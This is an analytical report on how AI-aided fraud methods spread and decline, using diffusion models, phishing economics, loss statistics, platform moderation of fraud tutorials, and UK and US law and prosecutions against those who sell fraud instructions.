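AI mainly lowers the barriers to entry by supplying pictures and conversation, and it takes over some of the typing. Hughes and colleagues, who use the same six stages, think a key obstacle to growth in many of these businesses is the dull work of administration, customer management and cashing out, which police and companies are trying to make harder. They also describe an unusually harsh environment for new ideas, in which nobody protects a criminal's unfinished product from competitors and information about what works spreads poorly. Tutorials partly solve the second problem, though the people who make them have reasons to mislead.

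Anderson and colleagues developed the stages from long experience of existing crimes. The stages are useful for asking what might stop a new method, but they don't predict dates or numbers of users.

### Copying and the shape of a wave

Marketing researchers have an equation that gives both. Frank Bass published it in 1969 to describe how households start buying a new kind of product, and Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey the many versions that have followed. It can be written as:

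dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

Here N is the number of people who have taken up the product so far, and M is the number who ever will. The left-hand side, dN/dt, is the number of new users per week. On the right, M − N is the number who have yet to start, and the first bracket is the chance that any one of them starts this week. In that bracket, the *coefficient of innovation*, p, covers people who start without being influenced by earlier users, perhaps because they saw an advertisement. The *coefficient of imitation*, q, measures how strongly existing users bring in others, and its effect grows with N/M, the share who have already started.

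Suppose that 10,000 people will eventually try a fraud method, that p is 0.003 per week and that q is 0.5. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a fraud tutorial. At the start there is no one to copy, so about 30 people a week take up the method. By week 5 there are 635 users, and copying brings in ten times as many new users as everything else. The number of new users per week peaks at time ln(q/p)/(p + q), just after week 10, at about 1,265. By then nearly half of the 10,000 have started, and the weekly number falls from there because fewer people are left to recruit.

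Suppose platforms make the method harder to copy, for example by hiding the videos from recommendations, and that this halves q to 0.25.

| Week | New users per week, q = 0.5 | Total so far, q = 0.5 | New users per week, q = 0.25 | Total so far, q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 5 | 325 | 635 | 100 | 293 |
| 10 | 1,263 | 4,754 | 291 | 1,205 |
| 15 | 377 | 9,185 | 581 | 3,402 |
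| 20 | 36 | 9,929 | 579 | 6,500 |
| 25 | 3 | 9,994 | 289 | 8,686 |

With less copying, the peak comes later, at about week 17, and falls to 640 new users a week. The totals in both columns still approach 10,000 because M is unchanged.

The delay is useful mainly if someone closes the loophole in the meantime. If a company closes it at the end of week 12, about 7,130 people will have used the method in the fast wave and only 1,900 in the slow one. If nobody closes it, hiding the videos will have done little more than reduce use for several weeks.

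Publicity mainly makes the peak come earlier. Raising p tenfold, to 0.03, brings the peak forward to about week 5 but makes it only 11% higher. A famous person who shares a method for a day, as Musk did with Grok, raises p briefly. Whether the wave then continues depends on how many of the new users get others to copy them.

#### People who give up

Bass assumed that users never stop. Langrené and colleagues describe a later version, by Guarnera and Sebastiani, with an extra term for people who quit and may start again. This changes the conclusion about copying, because a lower q now reduces the number of active users in the long run. Suppose a fifth of active users quit each week. With q at 0.5, the number of active users settles at about 6,000. With q at 0.25, it settles at about 2,400, because fewer newcomers arrive to replace the people who quit.

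Fraud methods probably fit this version better than the original, because beginners often drop out. Pastrana, Hutchings and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring eWhoring*, found about 73,000 people who had posted about the subject on ten underground forums between 2008 and 2019. Around 80% had posted about it fewer than ten times, and only about 2,100 had done so 50 times or more. Some of those who posted little may have kept offending without posting, or may only have been curious. But if harm to victims is proportional to the number of active offenders, reducing copying does more lasting good than the original equation implies.

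Bass also assumed that everyone is equally likely to influence everyone else. *Empirically Grounded Agent-Based Models of Innovation Diffusion* (2016), a critical review of diffusion research, lists this as a limitation. But fraud against the pandemic loan programme spread through friendships, sometimes over long distances. A method that has worn out in one group of friends may therefore be just starting in another, and the national total will then show one long, low wave instead of several short ones.

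### Why returns fall

The Bass equation models the number of users but not what they earn. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) addresses earnings by comparing phishing to open-water fishing, where anyone can fish and nobody can reserve a share of the catch.

The argument starts from a limited pool of money that phishers can steal. The pool refills slowly, because a victim has less money left and is more careful with it. When few people are phishing, each extra hour adds to the total stolen. Past a certain point, extra effort depletes the pool so badly that the total falls. A single owner of the pool would stop before then, but independent phishers don't, because each keeps whatever he steals while everyone shares the damage. Newcomers keep arriving until the average phisher makes no more than he could make doing something else.

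In a made-up example, one offender working alone would make $1,000 a week, and each additional offender reduces everyone's weekly take by $1. If the best alternative is a job paying $400 a week, people will keep joining until 600 offenders are making $400 each and stealing $240,000 in total. Suppose a new tool then does half the work, so people are willing to steal for $200 a week. The first people to get the tool do well, but others join until 800 offenders are making $200 each. The total stolen falls to $160,000 a week, while the number of offenders rises by a third.

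Herley and Florêncio conclude from this, contrary to the usual reading of crime statistics, that easier phishing lowers total losses and that a rise in phishing emails is a sign that phishing pays badly, just as a fishing fleet stays out longer when the fish have gone. Herley told Dark Reading, for *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, that automated work becomes low-skill work and pays accordingly.

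The first conclusion depends on where offenders start. If the alternative job in the example had paid $700, only 300 offenders would have taken part, stealing a total of $210,000. Halving the sum that makes offending worthwhile would then have brought in 350 more and raised the total to $227,500. Herley and Florêncio thought phishing was already past the point where new offenders add to the total, and cited an estimate that 66% of the population had received phishing emails. That was a reasonable inference for a crime that relied on mass email, but it is much less certain for romance fraud, because most people have never had a long conversation with a scammer and translation software can open up countries where offenders couldn't work before.

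They also assume that phishers leave when they could earn more elsewhere, and discuss why many don't. Some are gamblers who expect to get lucky. Others hear constantly that people are making money easily and conclude that they must be doing something wrong. Even if every phisher gave up after a few weeks, phishing would continue as long as new people believed the stories of easy money. This suits course sellers, and it means a method can keep attracting learners and victimising people well after it has stopped being profitable.

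#### What eWhoring paid

Members of the eWhoring forums posted payment screenshots to prove their earnings, and Pastrana and colleagues used these to make a rare estimate of how much people earn from a fraud they were taught. They collected 1,868 screenshots from 661 people and converted the amounts to dollars. The total was about $511,000, an average of $774 per person, and most people reported less than $1,000.

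The 50 highest earners had 55.5% of the money, an average of about $5,700 each, which leaves roughly $370 each, on average, for the other 611. One member posted 46 images showing earnings of $18,097 between March 2017 and December 2018, or around $820 a month. An instructor could truthfully advertise those earnings, but a typical learner would make in total about what this member made in two weeks.

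The figures could be too low, because members may have shown only some of their payments, and people who reported more money had generally posted more images. They could also be too high, because the 661 are a small minority of those who discussed the subject, and people who earned nothing had no screenshot to post. Sellers also had a good reason to inflate their screenshots. Some members posted earnings to promote mentoring or e-books, and Pastrana and colleagues suspect that the tutorials themselves were designed to increase demand for sets of images. This weakens their view that faking was unlikely because members had little to gain besides bragging rights.

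Even if these figures are accurate, they are small for work that took some people many months. They fit the commons argument well, as do the complaints of AI content farmers whose income fell as others copied them. But the study adds up earnings over whole careers, so it can't show whether pay per hour was falling.

### Why early forecasts miss the size of a wave

Even if the Bass equation describes how methods spread, an analyst can't find its most important number, the ceiling M, by fitting it to the first few weeks of data. Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) proved this in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, although the rate of copying is fairly easy to estimate early on.

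This is because M has almost no effect at first. The wave above has a ceiling of 10,000. A wave with a ceiling of 100,000, the same q and the same 30 newcomers a week at the start would have 382 users after four weeks, compared with 372 for the smaller wave. Random variation from week to week would hide that difference. After ten weeks the larger wave would have about 8,140 users and the smaller one about 4,750, but by then the smaller wave is already adding users at its peak rate.

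Baek and colleagues showed that a useful unbiased estimate of the ceiling, M, requires observing on the order of M to the power of two-thirds users. With fewer, the typical error is as large as M. For a ceiling of 10,000, this comes to 464 users, which the example wave reaches between weeks 4 and 5. When copying drives nearly all adoption, as it does with many kinds of information, a useful estimate isn't possible until at least two-thirds of the way to the peak. For an online craze that peaks in nine days, forecasters would have about three days' warning.

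Real forecasts show the same weakness. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) describes a Bass forecast of how many households would install solar panels. It missed the later figures by 47% on average, compared with 16% for a detailed model of household decisions, because the researchers fitted the curve while adoption was still at an early stage. The 2016 review cites marketing researchers who similarly complain that the equation needs plenty of data from around the time growth takes off, when a forecast is no longer much use.

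Crime is harder to forecast than the spread of solar panels because analysts see only some of the users. Suppose that one victim in ten complains. If that share stays constant, the curve of complaints has the same shape as the true curve at a tenth of the height, because multiplying N and M by the same fraction leaves the Bass equation unchanged. Analysts could then use complaints to forecast when a wave will peak, but not how many people it involves. If the share changes, as it did when a new law made US platforms report more cases, even the timing becomes unreliable.

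Outside knowledge of M can solve part of the problem. Baek and colleagues found that estimates can improve when they start from such knowledge, and they used this approach to build one of the first county-level COVID-19 forecasts in the United States. A forecast for a new refund trick might start from the number of people who used the last method that needed the same tools and a similar willingness to take risks. That would be a better starting point than three weeks of rising complaints. This only works if researchers have counted users of the earlier methods, and for most frauds they haven't.

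### Early signs, and how they mislead

Since the curve is so uninformative at first, analysts have to look for other evidence that a method is about to grow, though none of it measures offending directly.

**New model features** are the only sign that can appear before anyone has used the method. When a company adds a feature that combines several steps of a known kind of abuse, as xAI did with image editing on X, an analyst can see the danger on the day of release. Writing such a warning takes little work, since it requires only a crime script and the release notes. But many of these warnings are false alarms, because companies release features constantly and few lead to a wave of abuse. Voice cloning removed a hard step from several frauds, yet amateurs on the forums still found it difficult to make money with it. A good warning has to consider which step the feature removes and whether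 another step, such as cashing out, will still stop most people.

**Search interest.** People usually look for a method before they use it. For the Kia and Hyundai thefts, searches for the videos rose about a month before searches for the thefts. But journalists, worried parents and curious teenagers search for the same words. Search data are also much less informative for methods people learn in private channels, and useless when the victim's post and the abuser's request appear on the same screen, because nobody needs to search.

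**Tutorial counts.** A sudden increase in lessons shows that instructors expect an audience. It is weak evidence that the method is profitable, because people have more reason to teach a method as its returns fall. The number of tutorials may therefore peak after the number of successful offenders does. Chatbots have made the count even less reliable, since forum members use them to write explanations of almost anything to gain reputation.

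**Prices of classes and tools.** The price of a class may rise because learners are doing well or because the instructor has found better testimonials. The price of a tool may fall because it has become easier to supply or because demand has dropped. Sellers of AI-made nude pictures, for example, would have to cut their prices if image generators began to produce such pictures for anyone who asked, but also if buyers lost interest. Prices are more informative alongside the number of sales, though forums usually show only the asking price. If the price halves and sales triple, the tool has probably become easier to supply. If both fall, the method is probably wearing out.

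**Resale of accounts.** Offenders need accounts before they can approach anyone, so trade in accounts can be an early sign of fraud, especially when the accounts suit one particular kind. Pastrana and colleagues found that most eWhoring-related threads on a username-trading forum advertised chat accounts with feminine names. Trade in AI accounts is a much less specific sign, because many buyers only want cheaper access for ordinary programming and some sellers have no accounts to sell.

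The same researchers also looked at the end of the process, when members swap one kind of money for another on an exchange board. People active in eWhoring started 1,498 threads offering Amazon gift cards and only 310 asking for them, as one would expect if buyers paid in gift cards. Here too, the sign misses many of the people who matter most, since 27 of the 50 highest earners had never started a thread on the board. They may have cashed out in other ways or used different names.

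A phrase that appears in ten victims' complaints one week and a hundred the next is probably spreading among offenders. Complaints are useful because they come from people whom someone has actually tried to defraud, but they arrive late, some after months of grooming. A decline in matching phrases could mean that the fraud is fading or that offenders have started using chatbots to reword their messages.

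Several signs in the right order are more convincing than any one alone. If a feature's appearance is followed by searches, then by trade in the accounts the method needs, then by complaints describing the method, a wave is the simplest explanation. By the time the complaints arrive, though, the growth may be half over.

### The record of forecasts and loss figures

Many forecasts of AI-driven crime are scenarios with no date or number to check. Hughes and colleagues set out two of their own as upper and lower limits. In the upper one, the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person buys a package of automated services that does the work of a whole criminal gang and runs it alone. In the lower one, "Vibercrime", coding assistants make cybercrime easier to start but leave its economics much as they were.

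The upper scenario had not happened, according to forum evidence up to July 2026. The Russian-speaking operator of the QAnon channel comes closest, but he made very little money. Even the lower scenario overstated how much help beginners got, at least in hacking. The forecast that AI would enlarge existing operations was much more accurate. Hughes and colleagues saw the most disruption in bot farming, mass-produced approach messages and social frauds, and summarise the change as "an intensification and scaling" of services that criminals already rented. This evidence doesn't show what models released since then can do for a beginner. A scenario without a date can't be proved wrong, which is a reason to give it little credit when it seems to be coming true.

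An older forecast is easier to check. In 2008 Herley and Florêncio thought that total phishing losses were probably falling as tools improved, and they estimated annual US losses at about $61 million. They assumed that 0.37% of 165 million internet users typed a password into a fake site each year, that offenders got into half of those accounts, and that each of these victims lost $200. They warned that the estimate could be off by a factor of two or more. *Fieldwork experiences researching cybercriminals* (2023) quotes FBI figures for 2021, when 323,972 victims of phishing and its variants by text and phone reported losses of about $44 million, an average of $136 each.

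The two totals are surprisingly close for estimates made 13 years apart, and they support the view that phishing by itself remained a low-paid business. But the FBI's figure includes only people who complained. Phishing is also often the first step in a larger fraud, and the loss may then be recorded under another category. The totals are therefore consistent with the forecast, but they are a weak test of it.

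#### How far the loss figures can be trusted

Scoring a forecast of AI fraud requires more than one year of loss figures that separate AI fraud from other fraud. The FBI first counted AI complaints separately in its 2025 report, which gives a starting point but no trend. The FTC's 2024 total covers all fraud, whether or not the offender used AI. The average loss in the FBI's AI complaints was about $40,000, roughly fifty times what the average eWhoring seller reported earning in total, so beginners probably account for very little of the money.

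The count depends on victims noticing AI, so it could fall as cloned voices and chatbots improve, even while scammers use them more. It could also rise only because people have learned from the news to suspect AI in any scam.

Estimates of total losses are uncertain enough to hide a substantial AI effect. By the FTC's highest estimate for 2024, victims reported about 6% of what they lost. If that share rose by a tenth the next year, reported losses would rise by 10% with no increase in fraud, and a forecaster who had predicted a 10% rise because of AI would seem to have been right.

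Surveys of victims avoid the problem of unreported cases but have others, which Herley and Florêncio describe. A few people with very large losses can determine the national total, because researchers multiply the average loss by the size of the population. In a 2006 survey for the FTC, one respondent claimed to have lost $999,999 to identity theft and another $485,000. The researchers investigated both claims and excluded them. Including the smaller claim alone would have raised the national estimate from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion. The agency's previous survey, in 2003, estimated $47 billion, and the apparent fall of two-thirds may be due entirely to stricter checking. In another case, a company announced that phishing attacks had "soared" in 2007, although the rise was smaller than its survey's margin of error.

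Losses in AI fraud are likely to be just as lopsided, since a company that pays one fake executive can lose more than thousands of individuals combined. Forecasts of the number of victims or the median loss would be easier to test than forecasts of a national total. The FBI's figures for 2026 will give the first year-on-year comparison if the bureau counts AI complaints the same way.

### What a stronger or cheaper model would change

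A better model could affect each quantity in the Bass equation, though not equally. The effect on M, the number of possible users, is the clearest. People who couldn't write fluent English, hold a long conversation or edit a video could not use some methods, and a model that does this for them makes them possible users. Doubling M in the example, with p and q unchanged, leaves the peak in week 10 but doubles its height to about 2,530 new users a week. An early forecast would probably miss this, because the first weeks of data contain so little information about M.

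The coefficient of imitation, q, depends on how easily a newcomer can repeat a method. A stronger model raises q by turning a ten-step lesson into a single request that anyone can copy from a screenshot. If q rises to 0.75 and M doubles, the peak comes in week 7 and reaches about 3,780 new users a week, three times the original. Defenders would have three weeks less to respond. Companies that advertise a new feature also raise p, but this matters less once most new users are copying others.

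Stronger models might also make fewer people quit. Buyers often rejected beginners at eWhoring, and an assistant that writes better replies might help some beginners get past the first bad week. But victims would also face more offenders, all using the same assistant, and would become warier. Beginners who arrived late would then earn less and give up sooner.

A cheaper tool affects fraud mainly by lowering the sum that makes offending worthwhile. In the commons example, halving this sum brought in 200 more offenders and cut the total amount stolen by a third. A model that opened new markets, for instance by translating well into languages that scammers had neglected, would enlarge the pool of money. If the pool grew by half and the alternative job still paid $400, about 730 offenders would steal roughly $293,000 a week, up from $240,000. In this example, cheaper tools reduce total losses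 and larger markets raise them, but both increase the number of people committing fraud.

Scam compounds may respond more strongly to the price of AI than amateurs do. A chatbot subscription is already cheap for someone at home, whereas compounds were still choosing trafficked workers over AI because the workers cost less. If AI becomes cheaper, the number of scam conversations could rise very quickly without any new offenders, and the Bass equation would not capture that rise because it models only the number of offenders.

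## Removing instructions and prosecuting those who sell them

Removing a lesson slows copying, which delays a wave of misuse and gives companies time to close the loophole. A platform can remove a lesson within minutes of finding it, wherever the instructor lives. Prosecution takes years and reaches few people, but it can stop an instructor who would otherwise open a new account the same day.

### What the platforms forbid

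YouTube's *Harmful or dangerous content policy* bans videos that teach theft, demonstrate hacking meant to steal passwords or personal data, or explain how to trick people into giving up private information. It also covers links and spoken directions to other sites, so it should apply to an instructor who keeps the video itself harmless and sends viewers to Telegram for the rest of the lesson.

These rules cover lessons in romance fraud less clearly, because the learner steals no goods and breaks into nothing. YouTube warns that its list is incomplete, and its *Spam, deceptive practices and scams policies* ban scams in general. But that ban concerns people who take advantage of "the YouTube community", and romance fraud victims are usually on a dating site. TikTok's April 2024 guidelines had a similar gap, since they barred attempts to defraud "members of our community". TikTok has since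 replaced them, most recently with a version effective 24 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Coordinated inauthentic behavior and influence operations prohibition*. Moderators can still read such rules broadly, as TikTok did when it removed the videos of a man selling blackmail scripts.

Meta's *Fraud, Scams, and Deceptive Practices* policy bans many of the offers that draw learners in, including guaranteed returns, get-rich-quick opportunities and requests for money mules. Telegram's terms of service forbid using the app to scam people, but criminal channels with large audiences operate there.

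YouTube usually gives a channel only a warning the first time it breaks the rules, and the owner can clear the warning by taking a short training course. YouTube can close a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days, or close it at once if its whole purpose is to break a rule.

### Why tutorials are hard to find

Companies rely heavily on users to report bad posts, but people who follow a fraud channel have little reason to complain about it. The UK regulator Ofcom makes this point in its *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026), noting that material for committing fraud passes mainly between possible offenders.

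Coded vocabulary makes automatic filtering harder. Yahoo Boys call their victims "clients", which Raffile and colleagues describe as a way to avoid bans. A platform can't block the word because legitimate businesses use it too. Filters work better on criminal jargon that has no innocent meaning. Ofcom's draft rules proposed searching for keywords to find posts that sell stolen card details, according to ITPro's *Ofcom’s draft guidelines on illegal online content set stringent rules*. Instructors also have to keep their language clear enough for strangers to find the lesson.

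Titles and descriptions reveal little about whether a video is a scam. Bouma-Sims and Reaves (2021), in *A First Look at Scams on YouTube*, ran 74 searches that seemed likely to turn up scams. One person reviewed the 3,700 results and judged 668 to be scams, mostly offers of free gift cards or game currency, some of which claimed to work by hacking a company. After testing titles, descriptions and channel statistics, the researchers concluded that these couldn't separate the scams from the other videos. A platform therefore has to examine the video itself, as the system in *Beyond Metadata* does. That has become much more practical since 2021, because AI models can now follow what happens in a video.

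Even a good filter has trouble with fraud lessons because they are rare. Suppose a platform has a million videos about money and computer security, and 1,000 of them teach fraud. Saha Roy and colleagues' model achieved 96% accuracy on Telegram posts. A filter that is right 96% of the time about both fraud lessons and harmless videos will catch 960 lessons, but it will also flag 39,960 harmless videos, so only about one flagged video in 43 will be a lesson. The harmless ones will probably include many warnings, because a bank's video explaining a scam describes the same steps as a tutorial.

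YouTube allows otherwise forbidden material if it has an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purpose, so moderators have to judge why someone made a video. In 2019, YouTube removed videos from a channel for aspiring ethical hackers, who look for security flaws with the system owner's permission, and barred the channel from uploading for a week (9to5Google, 2019). YouTube later restored the videos and called the removal a mistake.

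Removing one copy of the instructions leaves the others in place, and anyone who has saved a script can post it again. Lessons in private groups are harder to find, because a platform may learn of them only if a member reports them.

### What removals have achieved

Bouma-Sims and Reaves checked the videos in their study again five months later, in September 2020. Their comparison of bad videos with others from the same searches is a rare measure of how quickly the bad ones disappear.

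| | Scam videos | Other videos |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 668 | 3,032 |
| Gone five months later | 201 (30%) | 322 (11%) |
| Median age when found | 268 days | 507 days |
| Median number of videos on the channel | 9 | 339 |
| Median number of subscribers | 35 | 20,400 |

At this rate, about half of the scam videos would still have been online after nearly ten months. Owners may have deleted some of the missing videos themselves, as they presumably did with the other videos. If scam videos disappeared for this reason as often as the others did, YouTube removed only about a fifth of them in five months.

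These were mostly videos that cheated the viewer. Tutorials may stay up longer, because a learner who finds a lesson useful has no reason to report it, unlike a viewer who was cheated. But the figures are six years old, and YouTube may now remove videos faster.

The table also suggests that penalties fall hardest on the wrong people. A scammer can replace a channel with 35 subscribers in an afternoon, but a security teacher can't rebuild an audience of 20,000 that quickly. YouTube's strikes seriously threaten anyone who has built an audience, including instructors with a personal following, but hardly threaten someone who uses disposable accounts.

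Evidence on displacement is mixed. The criminal group that tried to leave Telegram came back for lack of followers, but closing the largest forum for sexual deepfakes didn't reduce visits to nudify sites. This may be because followers have to learn where an instructor has gone, whereas anyone who wants a fake nude can search for another site.

Banning a topic seems to reduce open discussion of it without ending it. The eWhoring forum apparently banned blackmail, but a few tutorials suggested it anyway. Without a count from before the ban, nobody can tell how many would have suggested it otherwise.

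### British law

Someone who sells a fraud guide in the UK may be committing an offence under section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006. The section makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply an "article" knowing that its purpose is fraud, or intending that someone use it for fraud. An article can be a program or a file, and Ofcom's examples include "fraud bibles" and instruction manuals. The offence covers giving an article away as well as selling it.

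The other offence is encouraging or assisting a crime, which covers urging someone to commit fraud or giving them substantial help, such as instructions. The instructor must intend the fraud to happen or believe it will. Neither offence requires a learner to have defrauded anyone, so prosecutors don't need the proof of causation that the sextortion research lacked.

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to have proportionate systems to "swiftly take down" illegal content, including content that amounts to these crimes, once they know about it. Content counts as illegal if there are reasonable grounds to infer that the person who posted it did what the offence describes, had the required state of mind and had no defence. This standard is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in a criminal court.

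Under Ofcom's guidance, moderators should infer intent if someone says that an article is for fraud and isn't obviously joking, or posts it in reply to a stranger who has asked for help committing fraud. Otherwise, they should consider how people are likely to use the article. If fraud is more likely than not, the content is illegal.

A pack of romance fraud scripts clearly fails this test. A voice cloning lesson is harder to judge, because many people clone voices for harmless reasons. The decision is easier if the lesson's description sends viewers to a channel that sells the scripts, since Ofcom specifically mentions posts that direct people elsewhere to find material for fraud.

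Ofcom treats bundles of cash, luxury cars and AI-generated images only as reasons to check a post sooner, because they are also common in lawful content. Its *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation* (2026), which closed on 2 October, proposes treating AI images in paid advertisements the same way. Another proposed warning sign is an advertising account sharing a phone number or device with an account that has already posted fraudulent advertisements, which could help identify sellers who return under a new name.

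Ofcom's guidance works less well for lessons from abroad. It tells moderators to treat content that encourages or assists fraud as illegal if the learner is British or in the UK. A lesson in which a Nigerian teaches other Nigerians to defraud people in Britain doesn't meet that condition, although the platform's own rules may still forbid it.

The Online Safety Act Network's *Annex D illegal content judgements guidance* objected that Ofcom's draft would lead to a narrow focus on removing content instead of a more systemic approach. For example, deleting one blackmail tutorial wouldn't stop TikTok from recommending guides for other frauds to people who had watched it.

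#### Manuals for AI-made child abuse images

The law is stricter about instructions for abusing children. In the UK it has been a crime merely to possess them since 2015, but the offence doesn't cover guides to making computer-generated child abuse images that look like photographs. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and reports child abuse images, discovered guides to making such images with AI, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

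Section 75 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* closes the gap in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Section 76 creates a possession offence in Scotland, with up to three years in prison. Prosecutors there won't have to show that someone meant to use the guide. Instead, the defendant will have to prove one of three things:

- a legitimate reason for having it;
- that they hadn't looked at it and had no reason to suspect what it contained;
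- that someone sent it without being asked, and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time.

Another section makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, possess or supply an AI tool adapted to produce the images.

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but none of these sections was in force in late August. The law firm DWF notes in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that only certain provisions took effect on 29 June. Making the images is already illegal, so prosecutors may be able to charge someone who writes a guide with encouraging or assisting that crime. Until section 75 takes effect, the delay mainly protects people who only have a copy of a guide.

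### American law

The United States protects general instruction much more strongly. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government can't punish someone for advocating crime unless the speech is meant and likely to produce imminent lawless action. A public tutorial will rarely meet that test, since a reader may act months later or not at all.

Courts have refused to protect some instructions as free speech. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead, ruling that speech that knowingly helps someone commit a crime isn't protected just because it is in a book. The publisher later settled, so no jury decided the case.

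Lawyers can't easily extend the decision to every how-to guide. The publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it meant to help criminals, a concession few instructors would make. The court also stressed how detailed the manual was, so a vague video about easy money would be much harder to sue over than a complete fraud script.

Tax fraud cases are more relevant to tutorials. In *United States v. Buttorff* (1978), an appeals court upheld the convictions of two men who had explained at public meetings how to avoid having tax withheld from wages by filing false forms. In *United States v. Freeman* (1985), another appeals court overturned most of the counts against a man who had lectured on avoiding tax, because the trial judge hadn't told the jury that the law might protect his speech. It upheld the counts that involved helping people prepare false returns.

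Prosecutors in the United States would find it difficult to convict an instructor who posts a general guide and never hears from its readers. They would have a much stronger case against one who sells a class and corrects a learner's messages to a real victim. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post, so whether tutorials come down depends mainly on the companies' own rules.

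### Prosecutions

The clearest recent British case involved a 21-year-old student who sold 1,052 phishing kits imitating 69 organisations in 24 countries and gave advice and technical support on Telegram. He admitted supplying articles for use in fraud and encouraging or assisting offences that he believed others would commit. In July 2025 a court sentenced him to seven years in prison, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *University student who sold phishing kits to fraudsters jailed* (2025).

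He supplied the kits, offered tutorials on using them, had almost 700 online connections and earned £300,000, according to Credit Connect's *Student jailed after distributing criminal phishing kits that helped steal millions*. That is about £285 a kit. Prosecutors estimated the losses at £100 million or more, which is over £300 for every pound he earned.

Police arrested him in October 2023 and seized his devices, but he continued to support his customers on Telegram until they arrested him again the following May.

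Other sentences vary widely. In April 2025 another man received eight and a half years for offences that included supplying articles for use in fraud and encouraging or assisting a crime, according to the Crown Prosecution Service. The operator of a Telegram fraud channel that was once among the UK's largest was convicted in 2022 and got three years, Computer Weekly reported. An administrator of a Telegram channel that sold stolen cheques and bank logins got seven and a half years, according to the US Department of Justice. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy and identity theft, so the court didn't have to decide whether the law protected any instruction.

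In all four cases the sellers supplied tools, services or stolen data, which are easier to prove criminal than advice alone. None of the cases depended on AI, but neither British offence is limited to a particular technology, so both could apply to someone who sold face-swapping software with lessons on using it in romance fraud. These offences protect the learner's victims, whereas the FTC's cases over AI courses protected the people who bought the courses.

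#### Raids on scam schools

Nigerian authorities arrest learners as well as instructors. On 9 April 2026 the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission raided an alleged fraud academy in Abuja and arrested 31 people, including two suspected ringleaders. *EFCC busts alleged ‘yahoo academy’ in Abuja, arrests 31 suspects* (Azubuike, 2026) reports that officers found them during a lesson and seized 18 laptops. *EFCC Busts Yahoo Academy In FCT, Nabs 31 Suspects* (Oasis Magazine, 2026) includes the commission's statement that some trainees had travelled from Benue State because the owners had promised them jobs. If so, some of those arrested were also victims of the school.

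The National Crime Agency describes a similar case involving British investigators, with arrests at an alleged investment scam centre in Agbor, Nigeria. The centre targeted people in the UK and the US and was allegedly training young people to commit future frauds. Meta helped with the investigation. A raid like this removes the instructor, the equipment and the group at once, which no platform can do.

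Some Nigerians think police make such arrests almost at random. OCCRP's *Nigerian arrests 13 university students for internet fraud* describes a midnight raid on student hostels in which officers detained 70 people. Some of the students later protested with a banner that read "I am a medical student, not a Yahoo Boy". News reports of raids usually give the number of arrests, which is a poor measure of how many of those people had committed fraud.

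Schools may also adapt to raids. In *From Business Centres to Hustle Kingdoms*, Lazarus and Soares describe them as innovative and adaptive institutions, and Soares works for the commission that raids them. A new school needs little more than an apartment, some laptops and an instructor, so police would have to keep finding new ones.

### Arguments for and against removal

The case for removal is strongest for crimes that people can copy after watching a short video. The car thefts are good evidence that public videos can draw in people who wouldn't otherwise have offended. Removal can do much less about fraud that people learn from a brother or a friend, but it makes teaching less profitable by taking away the public posts that instructors need to find paying strangers.

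One objection to removal is that it destroys evidence. Much of what researchers know about eWhoring and sextortion comes from public guides. Platforms can avoid most of this loss by saving a copy of each guide for police and researchers before deleting it.

Leaving a guide online helps only if someone uses the information in it. In January 2024, Raffile and colleagues reported that Instagram, Snapchat and Wizz, an app for meeting new people, still weren't blocking the text of the most popular blackmail scripts, which had been public for more than two years.

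Over-removal is a more serious problem, and the British rules do little to discourage it. A platform may break the law by removing too little, but it can remove lawful videos under its own terms, and Ofcom can't force it to put them back. The Act requires companies to have particular regard to freedom of expression, but a security teacher whose video is wrongly removed still depends mostly on the platform being willing to restore it.

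Platforms could reduce the damage by having a person review a video before its owner receives a strike. In the earlier example, that would mean checking 40,920 videos to find 960 lessons. At five minutes each, the work would take about 3,400 hours, or roughly two years for one full-time employee. A large company could afford this, especially if it checked the most-viewed videos first, but a small forum probably couldn't.

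Critics also warn that instructors will move to closed groups, where police and researchers can't see them. Some will, and the learners who follow them are likely to be the most committed, so removing a channel may do little at first to reduce the number of victims.

But a closed group has more trouble replacing members. Suppose a platform closes a channel with 70,000 followers, about the average in the 2024 Telegram study, and a tenth of them move to an invite-only group. If a fifth of the remaining members lose interest each week and nobody new joins, about 750 will be left after ten weeks. Friends would bring in some new members, as they did in Ghana, but people casually scrolling through videos would no longer come across the lessons.

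## Making the other steps harder

A learner who finds a tutorial still has to carry it out. AI companies, platforms and banks control many of the steps that follow and can make them harder without seeing the tutorial.

### How small obstacles add up

Suppose, for illustration, that a fraud has six steps and each step stops 20% of the beginners who reach it. About 26% will finish (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). If a bank makes one step hard enough to stop 50%, about 16% will finish. Making all six steps slightly harder, so that each stops 26%, would have about the same effect.

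The same number of beginners finish whichever step gets harder, but there are fewer victims if that step comes before cashing out. Suppose victims pay at the fifth step and the offender cashes out at the sixth. Out of 1,000 beginners, 328 would take money from someone if only cashing out became harder, compared with 205 if an earlier step did. A bank that freezes the money at the last step may be able to return it, but by then a victim of blackmail or a false romance has already been harmed in other ways.

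The calculation assumes that everyone who reaches a step has the same chance of passing it, but people who get past the early steps tend to be more capable or persistent. Suppose that half of the beginners have a 95% chance of passing each step and the other half have a 65% chance. The first step still stops 20%, but the sixth stops only about 9% of those who reach it, and 41% of all beginners finish instead of 26%.

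A mentor who supplies accounts, a script and a money mule can also get a learner past three steps at once. People can try again, so a check that stops half of all attempts will stop only one in eight people who try three times. An obstacle therefore works best when a second attempt is hard, for example because it requires another bank account in a real person's name.

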